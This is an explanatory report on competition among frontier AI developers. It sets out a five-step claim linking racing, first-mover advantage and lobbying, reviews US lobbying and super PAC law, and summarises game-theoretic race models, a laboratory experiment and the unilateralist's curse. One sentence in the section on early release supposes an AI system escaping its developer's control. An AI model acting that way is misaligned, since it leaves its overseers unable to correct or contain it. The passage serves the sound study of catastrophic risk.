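# Racing, first-mover advantage and regulatory influence in frontier AI development

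## The claim and its five steps

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. There are few of them because training such a model takes enormous computing power, and American lawmakers have begun to define them by how much they use. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A failed Utah bill used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

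These companies compete hard, and many researchers who study severe risks from AI count the competition itself among the dangers. In its full form the worry is a causal claim about who ends up steering the technology. It has five premises:

1. Competition rewards speed over care.
2. The developers that see, or admit, the least risk deploy first.
3. Early deployment brings users and revenue that last.
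4. Revenue buys influence over rules and public opinion, and developers use that influence to keep rules light.
5. Safety-focused actors have less money, and so less influence over the technology's course.

Premise 1 depends on there being a race, a contest in which reaching a result before rivals is worth more than reaching it later. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) contains an early statement of the reasoning. If one company spends less on safety, security and impact evaluation and puts the savings into speed, its expected place in the race improves and its rivals' places get worse, so each rival has a reason to make the same cut. Once all of them have done so, in what is called a race to the bottom, their order is roughly what it was before, but every company is less careful than they would jointly have chosen. The argument holds even if safety work speeds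 development, as long as a dollar spent on it does so less than a dollar spent elsewhere.

All of that could happen among equally cautious companies. Premise 2 adds that companies differ in caution and that the race favors the less cautious. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that those prepared to abandon safety may arrive first. It also invokes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors could each take a risky step alone, so the least cautious of them decides for everyone. The words "see, or admit" cover both a developer that sincerely thinks the danger is small and one that knows better but keeps quiet. Outsiders can seldom tell the two apart, but this makes little difference to the claim because both release early.

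According to premise 3, the early developer gains a first-mover advantage, which is extra profit or market share that a firm keeps because it entered first, rather than because it is better or larger. This advantage might come from a network effect (the product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it) or from switching costs (the money, time or data a customer loses by changing supplier). If a developer leads only because its model is currently the best, a rival with a better model can take its customers away, and the developer gains very little from its hasty release.

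Premise 4 concerns regulatory influence, which is the difference an actor makes to the content, timing or enforcement of rules, compared with what would have happened without that actor. By this definition, a company that spends heavily to oppose a bill already certain to fail has had no influence. A related term, regulatory capture, means regulation directed away from the public interest and toward the interest of the regulated firms. Capture can also produce heavy rules, if a rich developer wants requirements that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet, but Premise 4 covers only the use of influence to keep rules light.

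In premise 5, a safety-focused actor is a developer, charity, researcher or official whose stated priority is preventing severe harm from AI, whether or not their conduct matches it. The premise makes two claims, that such actors have less money and that this reduces their influence. One could accept the first and still doubt the second, since scientific standing or public sympathy may bring influence that does not depend on money.

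### How the end feeds the beginning

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* argues that this is most plausibly because established industries bear more of the consequences of their own safety failures, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that a drug maker that cuts corners risks rejection by the regulator, huge liability and a ruined reputation, whereas most uses of AI need little or no official approval and the law on liability for AI harms is underdeveloped. The premises therefore form a loop. If developers use their influence to keep rules light (premise 4), they also preserve the conditions under which speed is more profitable than care (premise 1), and they start the next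 round of the race with more money.

Racing may also lead to lobbying more directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi survey of 272 experts, who gave their judgements over several rounds, includes a comment from an anonymous expert who thinks that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation. On this view, a developer lobbies because it is racing, whether or not its lead has earned it anything yet. This is one person's opinion, but if it is correct, the loop could still operate even if premise 3 is false, provided that someone, such as investors, pays the lobbyists in the meantime.

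The claim belongs to the study of catastrophic risk because the possible harm is so large and because it could happen without anyone in the loop intending it. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery, and existential when recovery is impossible. Much of the danger that one developer's speed creates is a hazard externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the company. An engineer who wants to ship before a rival does and a lobbyist who thinks a bill is badly drafted can both act reasonably from their own point of view. Some companies do behave worse, and the claim allows for this but does not depend on it. Grey and Segerie give the example of tobacco firms that kept selling their product after learning that it caused cancer.

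Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, argues in an online discussion that developers could race to the bottom even if they bore all the danger themselves, though the externality makes the race much worse. He compares it to an auction in which all bidders pay, whether or not they win, and people still use up resources competing for the prize. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) presents an economic model of firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, in which the danger likewise depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technical matters.

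### Three claims that resemble it

Large companies are powerful in many industries, including banking and oil. The five premises together make the narrower claim that a developer got its money by being early, got there early by taking less care, and now spends the money on protecting that arrangement. Google and Meta grew rich on advertising long before they sold access to chatbots. If either of them used advertising money to defeat an AI bill, that would be good evidence of corporate power in general but poor evidence that racing had paid for the victory.

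The claim describes several rich companies that remain close enough to one another for speed to matter. People also mistake it for a prediction that one company will monopolise AI. A secure monopolist would have nobody to race and could take its time, so a monopoly would remove the pressure in premise 1, even if it made the political influence in premise 4 worse.

The race between states, above all between the United States and China, is separate from the race between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* focuses mainly on the race between states and raises the concern that governments will place enormous value on being first to build AI far more capable than any human, and will find it harder to cooperate on safety research. A national law can bind all the companies in a country, but no comparable authority can bind two rival states. The two races are linked politically,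 because opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

### The companies and their investors

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, makes the Gemini models, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of his rocket business, SpaceX, in early 2026, and SpaceX went public that June. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) therefore calls SpaceX a "rocket-and-AI company".

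Anthropic is an obvious difficulty for premise 5. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents it as a company that puts safety first, yet its wealth makes it one of the winners of the race. Founded in San Francisco in 2021, it sells access to its Claude models through subscriptions and usage charges, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and would not give in to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. A promise to new shareholders is also a form of advertising, so it can only be judged by what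 Anthropic does. Anthropic may also be a difficulty for premise 2, depending on how early and how carefully it has released its models.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, supplies competing developers and so profits from the race whoever is ahead. It also has a political interest in the rules on selling chips to China, and its chief executive lobbied the administration on them for months, as Lau, Frame and colleagues describe in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a network of political committees that supports candidates who favour a national AI framework, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The rival network, Public First, promotes candidates who want stricter regulation and gets part of its money from Anthropic, according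 to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

Some of these companies own shares in their competitors. According to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google around 13%, and Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft all bought shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Google therefore gains when a direct competitor does well, and nobody can infer a company's political interests from its products alone.

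### Lobbying, campaign money and the states

American law regulates lobbying and election spending separately. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires registration with Congress for lobbying the federal government. Under the thresholds in force since January 2025, given in guidance from the Clerk of the House, a company with its own lobbyists must register once its lobbying costs exceed $16,000 in a quarter, and a lobbying firm once a client pays it more than $3,500. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's research and oversight office, describes the reporting rules and their enforcement. Registrants file quarterly reports that list the client, the lobbyists, the general issues, the chambers and agencies they approached, and their income or expenses. They also report political contributions twice a year. Congressional officers refer those who ignore a warning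 to the US Attorney's Office in Washington, which can bring a civil or criminal case.

These records have gaps. The Act counts someone as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A chief executive who occasionally meets a senator may not meet that threshold. The Act also doesn't cover lobbying of state governments, where much AI legislation begins.

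The main vehicle for spending on elections is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend without limit but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. An ordinary political action committee can take only $5,000 a year from an individual and give a candidate only $5,000 per election. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces the difference to two 2010 court rulings, which rested on the view that independent spending creates no risk of corruption. If a committee plans an advertisement with a candidate, the law treats the cost as a contribution and the limits apply. Super PACs must regularly publish reports of their finances. Companies may give to them, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not, according to *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* by the Federal Election Commission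 (FEC), which enforces these rules. A developer with a federal contract therefore could not contribute, but its executives could still give their own money.

Donors who want privacy can instead use a non-profit, usually a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation, named after a section of the tax code. Campaigning cannot be its primary activity, but the Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(4)s and Campaign Activity* relays the complaint that the tax authority has never made clear how to measure that. Such a group generally does not have to reveal its donors, and since a change announced in 2018 it does not have to name them on its tax filings either, according to Ballotpedia. One network, Leading the Future, combines a main super PAC, an affiliate for each major party and a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without disclosing its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking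 for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from the newsletter HR NEWS (2026).

Much of this money is spent on the question of which level of government should write the rules. Congress and the states can both legislate on AI, and federal preemption means that a national law or order overrides what the states have enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that, up to late November 2026, the main attempts at preemption had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. Critics deny that a president alone can override state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One sponsor has since proposed a "floor" that would leave more protective state laws in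 place.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports industry representatives' argument that conflicting state rules burden small companies most, and state legislators' reply that they acted because Congress had not. Federal preemption is relevant to premise 4 because a single weak federal law could loosen the rules in every state at once, though a strict one would tighten them.

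### What would refute each premise

1. Premise 1 would be false if developers under close competition took as much care as those with a comfortable lead.
2. Against premise 2 it would count decisively if the developers most worried about danger reached the market first as often as the least worried.
3. If customers readily left early entrants for better or cheaper models and took the revenue with them, premise 3 would fail.
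4. Premise 4 would fall if the rules came out the same however much developers spent, or if their spending mostly made the rules stricter.
5. Premise 5 would not survive a finding that safety-focused actors match their opponents in money, or that they shape the technology just as much with less.

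## How competition lowers the care developers take

Researchers cannot rerun the last decade of AI development with fewer competitors, so most of the reasoning about premise 1 uses mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced a model that several later papers extend or dispute.

### Two developers, one ahead

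In this model, each developer has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level.

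Each developer receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a developer does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two developers have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and e = 1. If both begin with complete safety, the leader scores −0.2 and its rival −0.4. The rival can overtake by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, and it has an incentive to do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The leader then regains the lead with a small cut, so the rival cuts further, and this continues until the rival has no precautions left. The rival's score is then 0.6, and the leader can stay just ahead with a safety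 level of 0.2. The leader still wins, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 80%.

The general rule takes only a few lines of algebra. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the rival must go just below s − lead, where "lead" is the difference between their capabilities. Since it would win with that level of safety, s − lead is also the payoff it can expect. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, s − lead = (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to:

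s = lead / e

If the lead is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety. Taking more care than the formula allows would give its rival a reason to overtake, and taking less would add risk without any benefit. At e = 0.5, the same two developers settle at a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% chance of disaster. The rival could still overtake by cutting its safety level to about 0.2, but it has no reason to. It values a win by the leader at half the leader's safety level of 0.4, which is about what it would get from winning at 0.2.

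This milder race is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because both developers do worse than if they had stayed completely safe. The leader's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.4 and the rival's from 0.5 to 0.2. With the formula, premise 1 also becomes a prediction that a developer will take more care when its lead is larger and less care when it stands to lose more if a rival wins.

Enmity in the model can come from a winner-take-all market as well as from dislike between developers. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the model to study one way of reducing enmity, a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If each developer pledged half to causes that all of them valued as highly as their own success, the effective enmity would halve, and the leader in the example above would go from a safety level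 of 0.2 to 0.4. Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. In their version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it works only if the losers trust a newly rich winner to pay.

### More rivals and more information

The example above used fixed capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger when each developer's capability is random, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely. A high maximum represents a technology in which skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and the danger is then lower in every version of the model. They compare three situations: developers know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

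When developers have no information, they all choose the same safety level. A small cut in safety raises a developer's chance of winning, but it also makes the AI more dangerous in the cases where the developer would have won anyway. These effects balance when the safety level equals the maximum capability divided by the product of e and the number of developers. If that figure is above 1, developers choose complete safety.

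With two developers, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity (e) of 1, the model's formulas give a disaster chance of zero when neither developer knows either one's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both capabilities are public. Knowledge increases the danger in this example because a developer that knows it is a close second can see that a modest cut in safety could win the race, and the leader can see this too. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

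Adding rivals usually makes disaster more likely. In the same example, going from two developers to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60% with no information and from 42% to 67% with full information. But when developers know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. If skill matters enough in that case, a larger field can reduce the danger because a weak developer is less likely to come first.

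Later work has challenged the assumptions behind the finding about information, which would otherwise count against asking developers to disclose more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score is certain to win, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, makes victory a matter of probability and varies how decisive a small lead is. In this model, public information has two opposite effects. Developers who discover that they are close together compete more recklessly, while those who discover that they are far apart relax. The first effect is stronger only in highly decisive races. In noisier races, where luck and the choice of research method also affect who wins, public information is often safer.

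Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm, and let the overall danger depend on a weighted sum of the winner's and the loser's precautions. They find that, for plausible weights, the danger rises as the loser's share of the weight grows. One reason is that losers tend to be weak developers, which take fewer precautions. The other is that each developer can now free-ride, leaving part of the work of keeping everyone safe to its competitor. This introduces the hazard externality, because a developer that spends less on safety now endangers its rival whether it wins or not.

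### Releasing early or letting a rival go first

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race that ends either safely or in disaster. Companies also decide when to release a particular product to the public, and competition can delay that release as well as hasten it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this decision with two firms and two periods.

Each of the two firms has an AI technology that may be unsafe. A safe technology earns profits and benefits consumers, but an unsafe one can cause a catastrophe, and the firm bears only part of the loss. If a firm deploys in the first period, everybody learns whether its technology is safe, and the firm can withdraw it in the second. A firm that waits can run a beta test, a limited trial that gives an imperfect signal of safety. The two technologies have positively correlated risks because AI developers build on similar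 methods, so evidence about the safety of one is also partial evidence about the other. A firm that enters alone in the first period keeps a larger market share after its rival arrives.

Choi and colleagues isolate the effect of competition by comparing what the two firms do separately with what they would do if they maximised their joint profit. They also assume that deploying has a negative expected payoff in the period when it happens, so a firm has reason to release early only if it expects later gains.

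If a beta test is perfect, firms can learn everything by waiting, and two firms acting together would both wait. When they act separately, each may still enter at once to capture a larger market share, even though neither gains an advantage over the other if both do so. The temptation grows with the first-mover advantage and with the correlation between the two technologies. Correlation matters because a head start takes customers from a rival only if the rival also has a safe product to sell, and correlation makes it more likely that both products are safe.

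If the risks are perfectly correlated and the beta test is poor, each firm can learn everything it wants to know from the other's release, without releasing anything itself. Each would therefore like the other to release first, and at most one enters, even where joint profit would be highest if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, and it is the opposite of what premise 1 predicts, though it results from the same competition.

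Whether the firms race or wait depends largely on how dangerous the technology seems. For a given first-mover advantage, they race when the probability of an unsafe technology is low and wait when it is higher. When it is higher still, they stay out altogether, as they would if they acted together. In some cases entering and waiting are both equilibria, and each firm enters only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. It arises when a beta test is more informative than watching the rival's release, and it makes races to the bottom considerably more common in their model.

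Choi and colleagues show that making firms pay for accidents would help little if nothing else changed. A monopolist's interest in early release matches the public's when the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its profit. If it pays for a tenth of the damage, for example, others bear nine times as much as it does, so consumers would have to gain nine times its profit. Setting liability to meet this condition would correct the hazard externality, but two competing firms could still release too early because each would want the other's customers. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing first-mover advantages and making technology less uniform, but concede that policymakers may have few ways to do either. They conclude that direct regulation based on risk assessments may be justified.

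The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and that it then does no further harm. This assumption is generous to the firms, and it suits a faulty self-driving car better than an AI system that escapes its developer's control. If withdrawal were impossible, firms could still learn from a rival's release, but waiting to see the result would not protect anyone from a catastrophe that had already happened.

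### How much of the haste comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much the prize for arriving early and the hazard externality each contribute.

Gan's model has three developers and covers a "takeoff period" from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research always receives 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower developer has more of it on reaching each level of capability, but also spends longer exposed to that level's dangers. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the value of all three.

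Developers compete for commercial leadership, and arriving earlier improves their chance of winning it. A developer one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three arrive at the same time.

Gan then asks how much safer the world must become before a developer accepts one more month of delay. Under a common rule, which sets the same research share for everyone so as to maximise their combined value, delay only postpones profits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a month is worth waiting for if it lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer counts only the third of its own hazard that falls on itself, which triples the figure to 0.75. Delay also reduces its chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5 points. The racing developer therefore refuses a month's delay unless it removes about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times as much as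 under the common rule.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
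| Common rule without a limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The difference between 18 and 69 months is Gan's main result. Most of it seems to come from the prize. If speed no longer affected who wins, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. That figure assumes the prize is removed before the externality. If each developer first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the prize afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the prize closes 65% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates weighs every private gain from speed three times as heavily, including a better chance at the prize.

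All these numbers describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. He assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability, then sets the strength of the prize to whatever value makes them choose that half. The prize therefore accounts for whatever the other forces leave unexplained, and its share is large partly because of the method, as Gan acknowledges for the hurdle figures. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 44% on average, so the externality becomes the larger part. Below about 12%, the method stops working, because the externality and ordinary impatience are already enough to push developers past the assumed speed. Gan notes that AI researchers in surveys give median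 probabilities of 5 to 10%. Those answers are not directly comparable, because they do not assume a takeoff at full speed, but someone who believed them might be able to explain the haste without the prize.

Gan's externality is also narrower than the one in the overall claim, because he counts only the damage that one developer does to other developers' value. A common rule that also included the public's losses would presumably be even stricter.

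### One developer's restraint

In Gan's model, a developer worried about the danger reduces it much less by slowing down alone than a rule binding all three developers would. If one developer cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from applying the same limit to all three. Milder restraint by one developer is about as ineffective relative to a common rule. Cutting capability research to 10% lowers the risk to 68% if one developer does it alone, compared with 52% under a common rule.

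Part of the reason is that two of the three sources of danger are still running, and part is how the rivals respond. A competitor's withdrawal makes the prize easier to win, which could lead the remaining developers to slow down or speed up. Gan finds that, for small changes among equal developers, their response depends on how large the prize is relative to what each developer keeps regardless of who wins. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times that amount, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three developers and a ratio of exactly three, so a small act of restraint by one produces no response from the others.

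*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* gives a more hopeful account. According to an explanation of the model from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of its three economists work, a developer that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, possibly to everyone's benefit. This is compatible with Gan's model, in which rivals also slow down when one developer makes a large cut, but the models differ on how much that achieves. Much also depends on whether the commitment is convincing, since a developer that could resume at any moment has not made a real commitment.

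Raising safety budgets without limiting speed has a similar weakness. If every developer in Gan's model had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the same safety budget were combined with a speed rule that applied to every developer. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, to leave the pace of development unchanged.

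In theory, complete openness would slow developers down where restraint cannot. If all developers published every capability finding immediately, each one's research would advance the frontier for all of them, so nobody could get ahead, and they would choose to slow to the pace of the common rule. According to Gan, real open releases fall short of this because they come with a delay, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals also read the publications.

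### When rivals can slow down together

The number of developers matters in nearly all of these models, but for different reasons. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* treats the industry's resources as a fixed pool, which developers divide between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed. In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own computing power, so the industry grows. Adding developers then intensifies racing if the total hazard at a given speed stays the same, as in the table above. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculates because more developers are taking the risk.

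*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* argues that beyond a critical number of firms, developers race even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist who co-wrote the paper, told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a developer whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology, and why some companies ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone frees each of them from the pressure to keep up. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they can also make it safer, because a developer with more to spend can invest in both speed and care.

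Models differ on whether a sufficiently frightening danger would stop the race by itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses real options theory, which puts a value on the ability to postpone an irreversible decision. It describes a "suicide region" in which developers deploy early despite a negative expected value, and finds that a larger catastrophe widens the gap between what they do and what would be best for society.

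Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, while the safety frontier advances independently at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays behind the frontier. Beyond it, the risk grows with the firm's distance from the frontier, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

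The firms now have a reason to hold back together. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster of more than 5% a year, pacing is worth more to both. Fudenberg and Koh show that, of these two patterns, only racing can last at low risk, either can last at intermediate risk, and only pacing can last at high risk. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing.

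Some of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what firms can do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other, pause and start again at any time, so a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to follow and knows that its advantage will be brief. In *Racing to the Precipice*, developers make a single choice they can't change, so they can't threaten to retaliate. An irreversible deployment is similarly final. Real development has elements of both, since companies train and release new models every few months but might take some steps only once.

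Fudenberg and Koh also reverse the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge of a rival's capabilities is dangerous because it lets a developer see how close the rival is. When firms can respond to one another over time, the same knowledge lets them check that nobody is cheating. Pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Companies have internal models that outsiders cannot see until release, and the longer that delay, the further a firm can get ahead before its rival notices.

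In the intermediate range, the model does not determine whether firms will race or pace. Two companies could end up racing only because each expects the other to, while another pair facing the same dangers and profits does not. A public agreement might help in that range, even without penalties, by changing what the companies expect. At low risk, an agreement without penalties would not help, since each company would gain by breaking it. A company may also well underestimate the danger, and would then race in a situation where Fudenberg and Koh's firms would pace.

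### An experiment with 338 players

The developers in these models all calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used human participants instead. They matched participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved a player one step forward, and "Unsafe" development, which moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

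Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 338 participants. The more often players chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers had preregistered their main hypotheses, committing to predictions before analysing the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. In the preregistered comparison, however, the 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose Unsafe. People's general attitude to risk, measured with a standard test, did not predict their choices either. Unsafe play was frequent even with a maximum risk of 90%.

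The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers ran after these predictions had failed. Such findings can suggest hypotheses, but a new experiment is needed to confirm them, because testing enough relationships will turn up some by chance. The most robust finding was that players tended to copy their opponents' Unsafe choices. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round, and this held across the different versions of the analysis. Players who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

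The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, a player with a larger lead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, as Armstrong and colleagues' formula would predict. But this relationship is only narrowly statistically significant when the analysis adjusts for each player's opening choice (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show slightly more Unsafe play with a larger lead.

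If copying drives unsafe play, a race could begin even when no one is in danger of losing. One player takes a risk, perhaps out of impatience, the other responds, and both carry on. Fernández Domingos and Han find a similar pattern in a simulation where strategies that earn more spread through a population. When the maximum risk is low, players who are always unsafe do best. At the middle level, the most successful strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at the highest level it is to open with Safe and then copy. The simulation fits the participants' behaviour best when the researchers allow for a lot of noise.

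Each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player, so the experiment is an approximate test of Dafoe's argument that developers would race even if they bore all of the danger themselves. Players often chose Unsafe, which is consistent with that argument. But no participants developed alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition on risk-taking from the effect of Unsafe's higher payoff.

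### From models to companies

Participants in a laboratory experiment choose between two buttons for a small payment. A company makes decisions worth billions over several years, and it has a board, lawyers and employees who may resign, all of which restrain it. But it also has investors who expect growth, so it isn't clear whether companies would take more or less care than the participants.

A more basic limitation is that the models assume much of what premise 1 needs to establish. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. Gan fixes the safety budget and lets the developers choose only how fast to go. Both are reasonable ways to study a trade-off between speed and care, but neither shows how severe it is inside a company, where the work that makes an AI model reliable may also make it easier to sell. Researchers would have to measure enmity,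 the decisiveness of a lead and the correlation between two companies' risks before they could use these formulas to predict how careful OpenAI or Google will be next year.

Most of these models also leave out money earned before the race ends. Gan's developers serve customers, but the revenue does not affect their decisions, and *Racing to the Precipice* has no customers. Fudenberg and Koh include continuing profits, and restraint holds up best in their model because firms that are already earning have something to lose. A company that earns well from its existing AI models might accept a slower pace more readily than one whose investors are paying for a future breakthrough.

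In these models, all developers also have the same view of the danger. Armstrong's two teams, Choi's two firms and Gan's three developers differ at most in their capabilities or in what they know about each other, and they cut corners because of their position in the race. Choi and colleagues mention work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) in which an AI developer and its regulator disagree about how much harm AI could do, but that model resembles a monopoly and has no race. Real developers disagree about the danger, often in public, and a race may favour whichever one is least worried.

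## Whether the least cautious developer moves first

Premise 2 holds that the developers who see, or admit, the least risk deploy first. A developer might see or admit little risk for three reasons. It might sincerely think the danger is small. Its interests might have distorted its judgement, since people more easily believe a product is safe when their salaries and shares depend on selling it. Or its leaders might privately consider the danger serious and tell the public otherwise.

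A developer releases a model once it estimates that the risk is below the level it will accept. Sincere optimism and wishful thinking both lower the estimate. Leaders who conceal what they believe may estimate the risk much as others do but accept more of it. Their reassuring statements don't make the model ready any sooner, but they may keep regulators and customers from objecting. Better evidence should correct sincere optimism, but it does less to correct wishful thinking and nothing to stop concealment, which outsiders usually discover only through leaks, lawsuits or employees who speak out.

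### The unilateralist's curse

The least worried developer can decide for everyone even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show this with a simple model. Several agents can each take an action that affects all of them. Each cares only about the common good and acts if its own estimate of the action's value is positive. The estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. But a single agent is enough to make the action happen, so the outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, not the average. As the group grows, the most favourable estimate gets further from the truth, even though the average tends to become more accurate. Auctions have a similar problem, the "winner's curse", because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

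Suppose that releasing an AI model carries a 10% risk of a severe accident. Five developers estimate the risk independently, and their estimates follow a bell curve around the true figure with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 5.3%. With ten developers, the lowest will average about 3.8%.

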